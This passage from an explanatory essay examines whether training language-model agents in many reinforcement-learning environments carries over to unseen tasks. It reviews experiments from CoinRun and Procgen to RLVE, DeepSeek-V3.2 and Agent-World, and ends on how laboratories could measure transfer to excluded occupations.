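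Waymo's explicit list of objects reduces some of this work, because the company can test much of the planning without simulating every pixel. But engineers then have to decide what belongs on the list, as they did for the modular stack. The separate safety layer also needs its own tests, including one to check that it doesn't stop the car when the officer is waving it through.

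## Do language models carry what they learn to work that had no environment?

The argument from precedent holds only if preparing for one case does little for others. Driving networks carried their skills to new roads, at least when those roads consisted of familiar pieces. Language models also carry over some of what they learn. Small models trained in a single environment typically gain a few points in others, though they sometimes lose some, and training in many environments helps more. But researchers have mostly tested this on tasks that resemble the training, so we can't tell whether a model that has practised bookkeeping could process insurance claims.

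### How do researchers test for transfer?

Suppose a laboratory trains a model in copies of a spreadsheet program, a chat program and an expense system, and wants to know whether this will help with customer records. It has to keep the customer-records program out of training and then test the model there. New spreadsheet tasks won't answer the question, because the model has already trained in the spreadsheet program. The laboratory also has to test the model before training, since a language model can often do part of a job without any practice. If the model scored 30% before and 34% afterwards, the training added four percentage points.

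To find out whether variety helps, the laboratory must change the number of environments and keep everything else the same. If it trained one model in 10 environments and another in 100 with ten times the compute, the second might do better only because it had more practice.

An environment that a model hasn't seen can closely resemble one it trained in. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, contrast a model that practises shopping on Amazon and then shops on eBay with one that goes from shopping to maths problems. They write that much of the published evidence for generalisation is of the first kind. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different things: collecting more attempts in the same environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules.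 Agents trained in a few fixed environments often fail badly when the rules change, so success on more tasks under the same rules is weak evidence that an agent will cope with new rules.

### How many video-game levels did it take?

OpenAI researchers measured a simple form of transfer well before language models could operate software. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on anything from 100 levels to an unlimited supply and then test them on new ones. Every agent got the same total amount of practice. The researchers repeated the experiment with mazes. These are average scores out of 100:

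| Training levels | CoinRun, trained levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, trained levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | | |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | | | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | | | 99.1 | 99.1 |

In CoinRun, the gap in performance between training levels and new levels shrank to about two points with 4,000 training levels. Mazes needed around 64,000, although they look simpler to a person.

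The agents did learn something general about each game. CoinRun can generate more than 4 billion levels, so the test would almost never have repeated any of the 4,000 an agent trained on, and memorising those would have helped little. The type of network also mattered, since an older and simpler one trained on the same 4,000 levels scored only 78.4 on new ones.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones, and larger networks generalised better. In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about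 the game in general. A vendor that sells hundreds of expense reports with the same layout could cause a similar problem.

A program made these levels at almost no cost. Having people write 10,000 tasks for one office program, at $200 to $2,000 each, would cost $2 million to $20 million. Since all the levels of a game follow the same rules, these experiments are closer to testing an agent on new tasks in a familiar spreadsheet program than to testing it on a new program. Neither study tested whether an agent that had mastered one game was better at another.

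### What does practice in one environment do for the others?

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran this harder test with language models. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in one environment at a time and then tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA asks questions that the model answers with a search engine, TextCraft is about crafting items as in the game Minecraft, ALFWorld sets household chores, and BabyAI is a world made of grid squares. The larger model scored as follows, with the environment it trained in shown in bold:

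| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

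Of the 20 scores in environments the model hadn't trained in, 15 rose and five fell. Some changes were large. Training with a search engine raised the score in WebShop, an online shop, by 18 points, while training in BabyAI lowered it by 18. The drop may have happened because the model learned to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at each step and WebShop doesn't.

Across both models, training added an average of 46 points in the environment where the model practiced and 3.4 points in each of the others. Practice in about 14 other environments would help as much as practice in the target if the gains added up, but they probably overlap, since a second online shop would mostly teach the same things as the first. Small gains could still matter in a collection of thousands of environments.

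Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the larger model trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17 to 78. Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments one after another and found that they forgot little of what they had learned. The second result is more direct evidence that models retain skills than an interviewee's willingness to drop tasks, though it comes from small models and only five environments.

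In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored higher in its training environment as training went on, but lower in environments it hadn't seen. They then looked for the kind of training environment that least harms performance elsewhere. Two traits seemed to help: requiring the model to pick out what matters from a lot of information, and requiring it to plan a long series of actions.

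Realism mattered less than one might expect. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the model for SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, better than training on ALFWorld did. ALFWorld is a simulated household where the model handles objects much as it does in SciWorld.

With only four environments, the link between the two traits and good transfer could have been chance. Liu and colleagues therefore added small amounts of irrelevant information to the model's training inputs and left the tasks unchanged. The model then did better in unseen environments, which is much stronger evidence. A model training for office work might therefore learn more from a cluttered inbox than from a tidy one. Reasoning step by step also helped the model keep its abilities elsewhere, even when it didn't raise the training score.

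### Do more environments help?

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested variety in a more controlled way. The team wrote 400 small environments by hand, each of which generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. When a model gets 90% of the hardest current problems right, the environment starts to produce harder ones. The researchers trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of these environments, with the same set-up each time, and tested them on 50 others.

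All four models did better on unseen environments with every increase in the number of training environments. A single environment could supply as many problems as the model had time to attempt, so the improvement must have come from the variety of environments rather than a larger number of problems.

The 50 test environments came from the same set of 400, though, and were all designed by the same people. Their puzzles were of new kinds, but the format would have been familiar to a model trained on 256 of the others. To test transfer to less similar tasks, Zeng and colleagues used a model of 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving on its original training problems. Training it in all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of maths, code and logic by 3.4 percentage points. More training on the original problems raised it by only 0.5 points, even with over three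 times the compute. The benchmarks still consist of short problems with checkable answers. Part of the advantage may also have come from fresh material of any kind, because the model had little left to learn from the original problems.

For work with software tools, the most informative experiment comes from DeepSeek. The company had an AI agent build environments automatically, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes:

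1. The agent receives a kind of task, such as planning a trip, finds or generates relevant data and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the data, such as one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a verifier, and corrects them until the solution passes.
4. It makes the task harder, adding tools if necessary.

In one task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the price of the second night's hotel determines how much it may spend on meals. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, or about 5% of the tasks it used to train V3.2 to use tools.

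To measure transfer, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it on these tasks alone. It then tested the model on three benchmarks whose environments and tools were not in the training set. In one of them, τ²-bench, the model serves simulated airline, shop and telecoms customers. The model improved on all three, and the company calls the gains substantial. An earlier version, V3.2-Exp, had practised only in search and coding environments and did not improve on the same benchmarks.

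This result can support either side of the argument. Practice in many small, artificial environments helped with tools the model had never used, while practice in search and coding did not, although both are demanding work with tools. But the successful training was also closer to the tests, since both mostly involve calling functions that read or change records while following a set of conditions. Planning a trip and changing an airline booking are different jobs, but they are much more like each other than like writing a strategy memo.

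*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes a similar system with 1,978 environments. Its models' average score on several tool-use benchmarks also rose with the number of environments. But the system regularly tests the model on new tasks, finds its weaknesses and creates more practice for them. This may train models well, but it partly automates covering cases one by one.

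It is less clear how quickly the benefit of each added environment shrinks. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three small models improved on a tool-use benchmark when the number of environments rose from 50 to 75, and again when it rose to 85. The second gain was smaller, which the paper treats as a sign of diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had been equally useful.

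### Will enough variety produce general skill?

Mechanize, which sells environments, thinks laboratories have so far trained models on too few kinds of task to see what variety can do. It expects that once models train in enough different environments, reinforcement learning will make a jump similar to the one language models made with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers usually took a model trained on some text and trained it further for each job, such as sorting reviews into good and bad. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a far larger and more varied set of text, and the model could attempt many jobs when given a few examples in the prompt.

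Zeng and colleagues' results fit this, since variety helped where more problems of the same kind would not have. A plausible explanation is that training on many checkable tasks teaches models habits that are useful almost anywhere, such as breaking a problem into steps. Barber and Denain quote Karpathy's observation that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'".

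The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker when it comes to the supply of training material. People had already written about nearly every subject before GPT-3 was trained, whereas somebody has to build each environment or have a model build it. Builders will also tend to make environments for work that is easy to check, so a collection of 100,000 could still contain almost nothing similar to negotiating a lease. Experiments with a few hundred or a few thousand environments are too small to show whether Mechanize is right about much larger numbers.

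In his Redwood Research post on environments, Ryan Greenblatt expects better environments mostly to keep progress on its existing trend. Transfer could still be substantial, because the past trend may already include the benefits of transfer.

One reader of the post objected that AI systems could speed things up by building the environments themselves. DeepSeek's 1,827 environments show that models can already do this for databases with simple tools. Zeng and colleagues tried it with leading models but found it hard to get clear instructions, varied problems and reliable verifiers without human help. So automatic construction seems to work best for environments that are already easy to make, and these may not add much variety.

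Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training environments, told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that "there's proof that some amount of generalization happens" but that "there are fundamental limitations". His company's interests don't clearly favour either claim, because customers will pay more for an environment that improves a model generally, but will need to buy more environments if it doesn't. The experiments with single environments support his view that some generalization happens now and that it is limited. They can't show that the limits are fundamental, because the models were small and had little variety to learn from.

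Transfer may also depend on the subject. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Liu and colleagues' findings suggest this may be because maths gives a model little practice at finding what it needs in a large amount of information. A maths problem usually fits in a few lines and doesn't change while the model works on it.

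The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports strong positive transfer for maths, code and science. But practice in one subject can help with another without the reverse being true. Other training may improve a model's maths, because the model has already read so much of it, even if practising maths does little to help it update customer records.

### How much did the model already know?

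Pretraining is probably the biggest difference between language models and both precedents. This early training on text teaches a model about invoices, refunds and angry customers before it enters its first environment. An expert system's rule base started out empty, early driving software had no general knowledge of the world, and the agents that played CoinRun had to learn from scratch what an obstacle was. Newer driving systems such as EMMA also benefit from pretraining.

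Liu and colleagues started with a Llama model that had a success rate near zero in both WebShop and SciWorld. In WebShop, 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised the rate to 34.4%. That is very little training, so the model probably already had most of the necessary skills and just had to learn how to use them in this shop. In SciWorld, even extensive reinforcement learning left the rate near zero, and the model had to imitate expert demonstrations before it could improve by trial and error.

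From the two starting scores alone, a laboratory would have thought the model equally unprepared for both. A little training can therefore be a useful test. If the score rises quickly, training may be bringing out something the model already knows, and the laboratory may need few tasks. If the score stays at zero, buying more of the same tasks won't help.

Imitation has a drawback, however. When Liu and colleagues later trained the model on something else, its performance dropped significantly on the kinds of work that the demonstrations hadn't covered, while staying stable on those they had. A laboratory could therefore make a model more reliable at bookkeeping and law and, without noticing, worse at a job that nobody included.

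*From Pixels to Digital Agents* likewise links strong transfer in maths, code and science to their large share of pretraining text. It finds that training on other subjects helps little with abstract logic, which appears less often in that text. If this holds for office work, transfer should be strongest in occupations with plenty of manuals, textbooks and worked examples, and weaker where people learn from colleagues and write little down, as Reed says of closing a funding round. Verifiers are often hardest to build for these less documented jobs too.

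The premise that preparation is narrow is less plausible for language models than it was for rule bases, because pretraining gives a model a large body of knowledge that a few practice tasks can teach it to use. But that knowledge came from text, not from the environments, so it doesn't guarantee that the thousandth environment will help as widely as the first.

### What can't outsiders find out?

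Suppose a new model is good at processing insurance claims. Without a full list of its training tasks, outsiders can't tell whether it carried over skills from bookkeeping or practised on 5,000 insurance tasks that the laboratory had bought six months earlier. The difference doesn't matter to a customer who only wants to process claims, but it matters a great deal to someone predicting how the model will do in an occupation for which nobody sells training tasks.

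Newly made tests only partly solve this problem. When DeepSeek gave 50 of its artificial tasks to other companies' models, GPT-5 solved 62% of them on the first attempt. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained on these tasks, because DeepSeek had only recently generated them for its own use. But OpenAI may well have trained on other tasks about planning trips or searching databases, and nobody outside the company can tell how similar those were.

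Even the vendors don't know which environments their customers bought elsewhere or built themselves. One founder also told Barber and Denain it would be hard to say how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much they use them to produce examples for a model to imitate.

A laboratory could test transfer properly by choosing a few occupations in advance and keeping all practice for them out of training. Each time it added environments, it would test the model on the excluded jobs, and it could publish the scores without revealing what it had trained on. It would also need to train a second model with the same compute but fewer environments, because a newer model might do better just from having read more text. Since no company wants to leave out a profitable occupation, the excluded jobs would probably be small, such as cataloguing a museum's collection or scheduling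 a ferry's crew.
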